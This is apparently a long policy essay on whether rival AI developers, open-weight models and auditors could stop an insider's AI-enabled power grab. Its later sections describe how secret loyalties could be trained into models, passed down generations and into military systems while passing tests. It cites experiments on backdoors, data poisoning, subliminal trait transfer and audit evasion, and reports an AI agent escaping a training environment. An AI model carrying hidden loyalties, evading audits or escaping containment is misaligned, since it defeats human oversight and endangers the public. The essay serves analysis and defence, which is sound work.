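Anyone who can run a model without permission can also remove its guardrails. The House committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Some models have few guardrails to begin with. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that in tests by CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

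Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned the fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Criminals have apparently started using such models. An attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, and the House committees cite public reports that the attacker's hacking tool ran on a DeepSeek model.

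The companies behind the open letter admit that developers can't control weights once they release them, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that other people can prevent harm after a model is released. For example, cybersecurity companies can fix vulnerabilities, and firms that make synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

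Buterin expects the defenders to win this contest in the long run. If everyone has an excellent tool for finding bugs, programmers will run it before they release their software, leaving few bugs for attackers. He may well be right about new software. For the software people use today, Project Glasswing's slow repairs and the Firefox experiment both suggest that attackers would benefit first. Biological weapons are a harder case, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

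An insider gains little from any of this, since they already have a better model and may be able to switch off its safeguards. The harm comes mainly from other people, but it could help an insider indirectly. In *d/acc*, an essay on selectively speeding up defensive technology, Buterin (2025) warns that if attack is easier than defence, someone may set themselves up as everyone's protector and stay at the top permanently. The head of the company with the best defensive AI would be an obvious candidate. Buterin therefore wants technology that favours defence as well as technology that spreads power, and says that open release alone does not justify speeding up frontier AI.

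Alexander thinks governments would panic after the first serious attack and ban open weights. He is neutral about such a ban and doubts that open weights can last. If he is right, the check could disappear just as frightened officials were handing more power to the leading company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers would release models in tiers, based on how safe they have proved. This would reduce misuse, but it would also hold back the most capable hacking models, which a defender would most want against an insider.

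### What they could do against an insider

Open-weight models would be most useful for defensive work that needs few copies and can be done with a somewhat weaker model. Buterin points out that protecting everyone from manipulation by AI is a very ambitious goal, but it may be enough to protect the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers. One large installation could probably serve a parliament and its staff. If it ran on computers disconnected from the internet, plotters would find it very hard to tamper with. It would have no information about that day's events, so officials could not use it to find out whether a coup had succeeded, but it could help them check a suspicious order or a supposed piece of evidence.

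Downloaded copies of open-weight models might matter even more after a coup. If the new ruler shut down every rival company, copies would still survive abroad and in private hands, and opponents could use them to find weaknesses in the ruler's systems. But the opponents would have far fewer chips than the ruler, and their models would become outdated.

An open-weight model can't reveal what an insider is doing on a company's own computers, and it has no staff to raise the alarm and no contract with the army. Someone with the authority to act on its results has to decide to use it. It is also a poor defence against a leading developer whose research has suddenly accelerated. An American agency that wanted one in reserve today would have to choose between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more capable but Chinese, and Washington is trying to keep Chinese models out of government.

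## Would rivals resist, stand aside or join?

A rival that knows about a power grab and could obstruct it still has to decide whether to do so. The sceptic expects it to resist because it would have a lot to lose under a new ruler. That gives the rival good reason to hope the attempt fails, but it may not be enough to make the rival accept the sacrifices needed to stop it. Its executives could instead stand aside or join the power grab.

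| Choice | If the power grab fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Keeps its independence and may win customers, but has paid for the fight | Is probably the new ruler's first target |
| Stand aside | Keeps its independence at no cost | Probably loses its independence later |
| Join | Risks prosecution and the loss of staff and customers | Gets protection or a share of the spoils, if the ruler keeps the promise |

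If the outcome were already certain, resisting would never be the best choice. A rival that knew the attempt would fail could save itself the trouble, and one that knew it would succeed would be safer keeping quiet or joining. So a self-interested company resists only if it thinks it can change the result. Suppose resisting lowers the plotter's chance of success by *d*, to *p*. Let *B* be the rival's loss if the power grab succeeds, *K* the cost of resisting and *R* the extra punishment for having resisted a winner. Resisting is better than standing aside when

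*dB* > *K* + *pR*.

Take a company for which *B* is 100, *K* is 5 and *R* is 50. If it could cut the power grab's chance of success from 50% to 20%, it would gain 30 and lose 15, so it should resist. If it could cut the chance only from 65% to 60%, it would gain 5 and lose 35, so it should not resist, even though it dislikes the power grab just as much.

A plotter can influence this calculation by making threats, which raise *R*, or by promising to leave the rival alone, which lowers *B*. In the first case, a promise that cut *B* from 100 to 40 would be enough to keep the rival out, because the rival's gain would fall to 12. But nobody could enforce the promise afterwards. A ruler with excellent AI would have little need for a second supplier and good reason to fear one, since it could arm the ruler's opponents. A rival should therefore heavily discount offers of safety, and discount offers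 of a share of power even more.

### Why a rival might pay the cost

Rivals' most dependable motive for resisting is probably the fear of being the next target. That fear should be strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides AI. Google or Meta might hope to survive under a new ruler by giving up AI and keeping their other businesses.

Exposing a competitor can also be profitable. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, briefly make the sceptic's argument that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Amodei argues that customers and the media reward companies for responsible conduct, and that people underestimate how strongly this pushes competitors to follow.

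Companies sometimes give up an advantage for safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that an AI agent got out of a closed training environment at OpenAI. OpenAI says it responded by pausing work on its strongest models in September, which had "a real competitive cost". Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead. These are the companies' own accounts, and in OpenAI's case the danger came from its own models, so the pause also protected it from blame. A company that gave up an advantage to fight a plot at another company would benefit less and face a greater risk of retaliation.

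Employees could push reluctant executives to act. Over 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that leading executives called for a slowdown soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning. So staff at competing companies can organise quickly and in public. But the July signatories included Amodei, several chief scientists and company co-founders, so signing took little courage. If executives preferred to ignore a plot, staff would find it much harder to make them resist it. Employees' influence will also shrink if AI takes over their work.

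### Waiting for another company to act

One credible warning might be enough to protect every company, so each would prefer another to give it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game with this structure. Everyone benefits if at least one player acts, only those who act bear the burden, and everyone loses if nobody does. Diekmann compares the result to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists observed among bystanders in emergencies, who each leave it to the others to help.

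Suppose *N* rivals know about the plot. Each gains *U* if somebody acts, and acting costs *K*. Let *q* be the chance that any one of them stays silent. A company that acts gets *U* − *K* for certain. A company that stays silent gets *U* unless all the others are silent too, which is worth

*U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

on average. If one option were better, every company would choose it, so in equilibrium the two must be equal. This gives the formula in Diekmann (1993):

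*q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

If each of *N* rivals stays silent with probability *q*, the chance that nobody acts is *q* to the power *N*. When acting uses up a fifth of the benefit, each of two rivals stays silent with a probability of 20%, so the chance that both do is 4%. With five rivals, each stays silent with a probability of about 67%, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 13%.

| Rivals that know | Acting costs 5% of the benefit | 20% of the benefit | 50% of the benefit |
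|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 1% | 9% | 35% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 4% | 17% | 46% |

Having more rivals therefore makes it more likely that someone notices a plot, but gives each one less reason to act. The loss a company expects from speaking up matters more than the number of companies. With five rivals, cutting that loss from a fifth of the benefit to a twentieth lowers the chance that all of them stay silent from 13% to 2%. A confidential way to report evidence to officials, or legal protection for a company that raises an alarm in good faith, could reduce the loss by that much.

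Real groups often do better than the theory predicts. *Let George Do It* repeats the result about group size but notes that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome such problems. The calculation also assumes identical players who can't communicate, whereas AI companies differ in size and can talk to each other. Diekmann notes that the game has other equilibria, in which one particular player acts and the rest don't, though players usually need to coordinate to reach one. The companies could coordinate in advance by agreeing that whoever first finds credible evidence will take it to a designated official.

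In other respects the game is too optimistic. It assumes that one volunteer is enough, which may be true of a warning but not of a defence that needs several companies' computing power. It also leaves out the effect of delay. If five companies each wait a few days to see whether another will speak up, a week-long coup could succeed.

### How often did states balance?

Scholars of international relations have names for the same three choices. A state *balances* when it builds its own strength or joins others against a dominant power. It *passes the buck* when it leaves this to others, and *bandwagons* when it sides with the stronger power. Kenneth Waltz's influential theory predicts that balances of power tend to form because no higher authority protects states from one another. The sceptic expects something similar of AI companies.

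History only weakly supports the idea that rivals will unite to stop one of them from dominating. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, deliberately looking beyond modern Europe, where most of the theory's evidence came from. It found no general tendency towards balance. Power sometimes stayed divided for a long time, and sometimes one state came to dominate. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), collects the cases. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one by one between 230 and 221 BC. They had allied against Qin many times, but it had broken up those alliances, partly by making separate deals with their members.

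The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed this book and three others. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, published on Duck of Minerva, he concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold. In the weak version, states still worry about relative power, but their efforts may not produce a balance. Similarly, every rival AI company might want to stop a power grab and take some steps against it, and the plotter might still win.

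Companies differ a good deal from states, in ways that make them less likely to resist in some respects and more likely in others. A state that failed to balance against a rising power risked conquest, and many still left the job to others, so we should not expect much more from executives who risk losing a business. Conquests also took years, which gave states time to change their minds. But companies live under governments with courts and police. If the government is not part of the plot, it can order a reluctant company to help, whereas no higher authority could compel a Chinese kingdom.

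The number of leading powers may matter too. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* studies three ancient systems with three great powers each, including China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD. It argues that when one of the three declines abruptly, the other two have a strong incentive to race to prey on it. The AI frontier has a roughly similar structure, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading powers. If a plot came to light at one of them, the other two might compete for its staff, chips and government contracts. These potential gains would encourage them to expose the plot, but the winner might end up with only one serious competitor.

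### Two companies or four

To join a power grab, a rival has to cooperate with a company it normally competes against. Economists have studied a milder form of such cooperation, in which companies keep prices high together. They call it tacit collusion when the companies never discuss it. In a typical experiment, participants run imaginary companies and choose how much to produce each round, and the price falls as total output rises. They all profit if everyone limits output, but each is tempted to produce more while the others hold back.

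The temptation grows with the number of companies. Suppose *n* identical companies have no production costs, the price falls steadily as output rises, and together they produce only what a monopolist would. A company that cheats while the others hold back multiplies its profit for that round by

(*n* + 1)² / (4*n*).

With two companies, cheating raises the profit by 12.5%. With four, it raises it by 56%.

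Laboratory results mostly fit this pattern. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found some collusion between two companies. Three companies tended to produce about as much as the standard theory of competition predicts, and groups of four or five never colluded. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier studies with two new experiments on 368 participants, and found that tacit collusion fell when the number of companies rose from two to three, and again from three to four. If this carried over to AI developers, four or five of them would be a much better safeguard than two.

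In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) compared groups of two, four and six companies, with and without non-binding written messages. Without messages, groups of two colluded more easily than larger groups, but when participants could write to each other, the number of companies made no significant difference. The heads of AI companies can also talk to each other, so a field of four may protect the public less than experiments without communication suggest.

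Real markets are also less reassuring than laboratory ones. Collusion collapses in experiments with three or more companies, but real industries with that many do collude. *Institutional Authority and Collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) starts from this puzzle and tests hierarchy as one explanation. When participants left production decisions to middle managers who deferred to authority, and informally nudged those managers, even four companies colluded more. If a company had replaced its managers with obedient AI, it might not need the nudges.

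None of these experiments involved anything like seizing a state. Companies can sustain price collusion because they meet again and can punish a cheat in the next round. After a successful coup there may be no next round, since the partner who controls the government can get rid of the others. That makes a joint power grab harder to arrange than a cartel, though the prize is far larger. The experiments give more support to Owen Cotton-Barratt's warning that a few powerful AI projects might collude, because projects that shared control from the beginning would have less reason to betray one another than a plotter and a late recruit would.

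### Investors, landlords and customers

The calculations above assume each company is independent, but the leading developers are linked by investments and computing deals. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and both supply it with computing power. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. At the same time, Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. SpaceX owns a competing developer and rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

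A rival that owns part of a company would lose money by exposing a plot there. If it owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and the news halved the company's value, it would lose $50 billion. In the volunteer's dilemma this loss raises *K*, and a stake that large could make silence much more likely. But a big investor also hears more than an outsider does, and may be able to demand answers from the board without yet having enough evidence for an accusation.

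A company is a stronger check on its customers than on its suppliers. If insiders at Anthropic were the plotters, Google could threaten to cut off some of their chips, which gives it more power than an ordinary competitor has. If the plotters were at Google, Anthropic would have to consider whether it could still train and run its models after accusing them. A supplier that serves everybody, such as Nvidia, has the most leverage but may be the least willing to use it, because it earns money whichever developer wins.

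OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it, to avoid a reckless race at the end. The charter left OpenAI to judge which projects deserved help. The promise has had no visible effect, as OpenAI has gone on competing with Anthropic throughout 2026. It would not oblige anyone to assist a known plotter, but an insider planning a power grab would try hard to look value-aligned and safety-conscious. A rival that took the promise seriously might then merge its efforts with the leader's just when its independence was most useful.

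### Agreeing to slow down together

In 2026, developers began to discuss acting jointly on a large scale. In September, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the pace of unchecked AI progress. He expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that a day later OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

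Altman and Brockman went further in their post of 30 November, proposing that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't.

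Such agreements might make a power grab harder. Anthropic has said that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the most developed scheme, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others.
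3. The others pause work on similar models while researchers investigate and reduce the danger.
4. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Enforcing a shared limit on AI capability would require companies to let somebody check their training in progress, which would make it much harder for one of them to build a far stronger model in secret. The limit would also stop the leader from pulling away. If everyone had to wait at the same level, a developer four months behind would catch up in four months.

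The benefit of a pause depends on how well compliance is checked, because a company that cheated could gain a large lead. If one company secretly kept improving at 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, twice the rate since late 2024, while the others stopped for six months, it would gain 14 points on them. That is far more than the gap between the top companies' public models today. Checks on training would also reveal little about how executives use the models they already have.

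The same talks could instead make the companies better at acting together against everybody else. Their leaders would get used to settling important questions among themselves and learn how far they could trust one another. An agreement might also keep out newcomers who could have become independent rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation at all.

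Stan reports that four consumers filed a lawsuit in California on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Agreeing to build AI more slowly is very different from agreeing to seize a government, and nothing in the proposals suggests that any of these executives wants to seize one.

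A joint pause looks like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which courts normally condemn without considering the reasons for it. Felstead explains that the features that would make a pause effective, including firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, would also prove that the companies had made an illegal deal. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk but achieves little. A joint pause would be easier to defend if each company signed a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. However, one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

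The defence that the agreement protects the public might not work either. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition endangered public safety. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage helpful contacts that fall well short of a pause, such as joint safety testing and information sharing (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A standing arrangement for rivals to warn one another about a plot might worry lawyers for the same reason, although reporting a crime to the police does not restrict anyone's output.

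Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. A statute would also help prevent power grabs, because public officials could carry out the inspections and publish the rules, which would open the companies to scrutiny without their executives having to bargain in private. At present, the companies are talking, but they have not set up any inspection of one another, apart from the evaluators that some of them admit voluntarily, and they have not agreed on any limit that an inspector could enforce.

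### Striking first

Fear that someone else will seize power can tempt an insider to do so first. The temptation is stronger when the insider's lead may vanish in two months, because they have to use it soon or not at all, whereas an insider with a large, secure lead can wait. A tiny lead offers little chance of success, so the most dangerous lead is probably one that is large enough to make an attempt worthwhile but unlikely to last.

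One reader of Forethought's report on coups suggested that leaders who fear a coup may make sure that their own side carries out any coup that happens. Another replied that this amounts to "doing a coup before someone else does". In a third comment, a reader said that if people can use AI to take over, they have a much stronger incentive to race, because the winner gains personal dominance and the losers fall completely under someone else's control.

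A sensible answer in the same discussion is that nearly everyone would do better to join together and make coups impossible. Only one small group can win such a contest, so any one person's chance is tiny, and allies can turn on each other. The commenter who raised the problem agreed, but doubted that leaders always see this. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union kept supporting dictators of doubtful loyalty because each feared the other side's dictators more.

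Several rivals also means several companies whose insiders might try. Suppose that with one dominant developer there is a 2% chance that its insiders attempt a power grab, and a 60% chance that an attempt succeeds. The overall chance of a successful power grab is then 1.2%. Now suppose there are three equal developers, each with the same 2% chance of an attempt, and that rivalry cuts the chance of success to 20%. The chance of at least one attempt is

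1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

and the chance of a success is again about 1.2%. If fear of the others doubled each developer's chance of an attempt to 4%, the chance of a success would rise to about 2.3%. All of these numbers are invented, and a steeper fall in the chance of success would reverse the result. At 5%, for example, even the frightened developers would produce a successful power grab only about 0.6% of the time. They would still make an attempt 11.5% of the time, though, and a failed coup can do a great deal of harm.

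## Which power grabs could succeed against equal rivals?

An insider may not need better AI than rivals have if soldiers, officials or a president already depend on what the insider's company sells. The sceptical argument rests on the assumption that a power grab is a contest that the company with the better AI wins. Even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had equally good models and always would, an insider at one of them could succeed if the other two didn't notice the attempt, couldn't stop it or didn't want to. This could happen even though the argument's premises would all hold, namely that rivals are close, that they will stay close and that a small lead isn't enough.

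### From a chief executive's orders to an army's drones

A secret loyalty gets around the premise that rivals would notice. Forethought's report on coups describes how one might spread from a company's offices to the armed forces:

1. A company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits too, but managers argue successfully that these would hurt productivity.
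2. The chief executive orders this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Forethought points out that this may not be illegal, so a model trained only to respect the law might comply.
3. Each loyal generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, with few people left to see it happen.
4. The armed forces buy systems that these models designed or control. They test the systems carefully, but the loyalty is already there, and the models can put great effort into passing.
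5. The systems do their jobs until the chief executive orders a coup.

None of these steps requires the company to be ahead of its rivals. Its AI has to be good enough to win military contracts, and everything before that happens on its own computers, where competitors can't see it.

The plan could still go wrong. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that training might produce a different loyalty from the one the plotter wanted. For example, a model taught to favour North Korea's leader might start to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would give it away. The essay argues that this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because planted loyalties have behaved as intended in experiments so far. It suggests that defenders have a better opportunity in the second step, when a person has to tell the AI researchers what to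 do in something close to ordinary language. Anyone who could read those messages might catch the plot, but rivals can't read them.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf, but may soon gain both. Governments are already adopting AI. Banerjee and Aarne report that 64% of US federal employees use it daily or several times a week, and that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting.

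The agenda also describes a deployed model that deferred to its owner without telling users. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged this and called it unintended. A loyalty that someone had deliberately planted and hidden would be much harder to find.

### What auditors can find

A rival with an equally good model could offer to examine the suspect model. Its chances of finding a problem would depend on what it was allowed to see.

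Rival developers can talk to a company's model, as any customer can. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small models to serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that might benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them in about 70% of test conversations. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The researchers then questioned the models in five ways and detected nothing, even when they used their knowledge of what triggered the behaviour. When they named the politician and asked directly about a loyalty, they exposed it in 10% to 17% of attempts.

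Those rates are better than they look, because an auditor can ask again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of thirty succeeds is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The LessWrong essay counts only about 25 people whom a model is most likely to serve, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, so an auditor could try thirty questions about each with 750 questions in all. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* likewise argues that loyalty to a specific person gives defenders a place to start. However, the success rate fell to 3% or less when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with a much larger amount of ordinary training data. They also knew what a true confession would look like, which a real auditor would not.

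In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator question each one and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations that used ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and made little difference for those that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a frontier developer could probably do better today.

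It is less clear how much auditors gain from seeing a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger describe a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which methods that use this activity could recover hidden objectives, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering internal activity were less useful overall than the best ways of questioning a model. On the easier models, these tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47%. Lamerton and Roger did not try such tools on their own loyal models.

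Lamerton and Roger got their best results with training data. They had an AI monitor rate how worrying samples of the data were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were planted ones. When about 3% was planted, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, but a single real example would be enough to start an investigation.

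A rival that can only buy access to the suspect model is limited to questioning it, which works poorly unless the rival guesses whom the model serves. The rival can't inspect the training data, because the plotter's company holds it.

### A head of state as an ally

Without a government's help, rivals can do little to stop a plot, so they are a weak check on an insider who allies with the head of state. The two can do much of their work in public. The government can order the other companies to withdraw their models, so the president doesn't have to outwit those models. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, for reasons unrelated to a coup.

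Forethought describes how military AI might openly be made loyal to a president. During a confrontation with another power, the president argues that robot soldiers should obey the commander-in-chief, and the army is in a hurry to deploy them. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. Competitors might understand the danger but have no authority to change the design.

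Equally good AI would protect the president's opponents from only some of what might follow. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state uses a huge AI workforce to win elections with carefully targeted messages, watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. An opposition party with similar AI could answer the messages, but it could not make prosecutors treat both parties alike or stop the president from replacing election officials with obedient AI. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. Opponents don't have those powers, so even a better model would not let them do the same.

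Having several developers may even make it easier for a president to find a partner. Suppose the head of each company has a 10% chance of agreeing to help, independently of the others. With one company the chance of finding an accomplice is 10%, but with five it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The 10% figure is invented, but a president needs only one willing supplier. If the companies are equal, any of them could fill that role.

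Forethought suggests that developers restrict such uses in their contracts with governments, since a government can't change a contract's terms on its own. It also wants developers to train models to refuse illegal orders. These measures would work best if every frontier developer adopted them. If one did not, the president could buy an equally good model from that company. Open-weight models would be a slightly worse alternative that no developer could withhold.

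### Small groups that take over large ones

Paul Christiano thought that a major nation, though not a corporation, might pull decisively ahead, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small entities commonly gain control of large ones.

The two views are compatible. If one country can pull far ahead of the others, and a small group can take control of it, the group gains an advantage its company never had over other companies. Forethought similarly warns that very fast AI progress could give one country extreme dominance, so the leaders of a coup there might eventually control the rest of the world too.

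Capturing a major state is the doubtful step, because there is little direct evidence that a company's insiders could do it, although the idea is plausible. Kokotajlo doesn't say in his review how often small groups succeed at such captures, and he was usually imagining a corporation that its own AI systems had already taken over, not one with an ambitious chief executive. Forethought cites over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but military officers or other elites carried those out by using or threatening force.

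AI might make governments easier to capture. Forethought compares the effects of AI to the "resource curse", in which a government that gets its revenue from oil or minerals depends less on its citizens' taxes and becomes less accountable to them. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous and more reason to serve those companies' interests.

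Rivals may not notice a power grab through lobbying, because it may not look like a plot. Lobbying is legal and routine for large companies. Forethought warns that some misuse of AI to prepare a coup may look like ordinary political work, and that a pattern might appear only over many sessions. A rival could still lobby against the plotter with equally good AI, so having equal rivals should help more here than against a president's orders. But AI companies share some interests, such as light regulation and large government contracts, and rivals who lobby for these might unknowingly help the plotter.

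### The rival that isn't installed

Rivals with equally good models could still fail to stop a power grab if only one company's model runs an army's logistics, because the army can't use a rival's model until someone installs it. If a ministry needs two months to approve and connect another company's model, that model can't help during a coup that lasts a week.

The dependence can also continue after the contract ends. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese spies corrupt an American company's coding assistant so that it adds subtle flaws to the software it writes. When the company discovers this nine months later, nobody can tell which new code is safe, and the government and private companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure. An insider at the company could do the same damage. A competitor's assistant could take over the programming at once, but the flaws would remain in software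 already in use.

The obvious remedy is to buy from several suppliers, as both Forethought and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommend. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of being disloyal. An army with one supplier then has a 5% chance that all its systems are disloyal. If it divides its orders equally among three suppliers, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 14%, but the chance that two or more are, which would make most of its systems disloyal, is 0.7%.

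That is a good trade only if the loyal machines would intervene without orders. If they waited for orders, a third of an army's drones might be enough to seize power, as a few battalions have been in past coups.

The suppliers also have to be independent of one another. Three drone manufacturers offer little protection if they all use the same company's AI to design their drones. Forethought therefore wants several AI developers involved in both designing and piloting military systems. It also proposes a human-controlled off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

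### Faults that several companies share

The 0.7% risk of losing most of the army's machines, calculated above, applies only if suppliers fail independently. A 1% chance of a fault affecting all three would more than double that risk. Such a fault also weakens the case that rivals could stop an attempt, because the AI they offered as a replacement would be compromised too.

Training data could plant the same hidden behaviour in several developers' models. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Developers train on much of the same public text, so the same documents could reach several of them.

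Models might also pass traits to one another through data that looks meaningless, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original study's main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student generally named the teacher's more often than a control student did, though for a few animals the effect went the other way.

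Political preferences passed between models as well. A student built on the Chinese model Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. Students built on the French model Ministral showed almost no effect.

A model that likes a politician is very different from one that secretly works for that politician. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, came somewhat closer to the second case by testing a hidden behaviour with a trigger. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student model trained on number lists that contained no names and no French, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. Dubiński and colleagues ran the experiment partly because they worry that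 secret loyalties could spread this way.

However, in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences passed only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt into a finished product. For example, a love of owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher's numbers contain traces specific to that model, and that a student with the same base model can reconstruct the teacher's bias from them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each train their own base models, so the danger of a preference passing from one company's models to another's is much lower.

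Later work has weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how often a student developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student had. The last column gives the median increase in the probability of naming the animal in those trials.

| Teacher and student | Trials in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those trials |
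|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Separate companies are therefore well protected, though not completely. The protection is weakest for companies that adapt the same open-weight model, because their products share a base. It may also be weaker for developers that distill a competitor's model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. The millions of exchanges that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting are probably closer to this broad training data than to lists of numbers.

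The same limit could make Forethought's chain harder to sustain. If a company trains each generation of models from new starting weights, a loyalty is unlikely to pass to the next one by accident. The loyal models would have to plant it each time, and each attempt would give the company's staff or evaluators another chance to catch them.

Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and blocks a hidden trait during distillation without knowing what the trait is. The researchers tested it on one small model, with traits that showed consistently across tasks. They have not tried it on behaviours that appear only after a trigger, as a secret loyalty might.

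### Models that check each other

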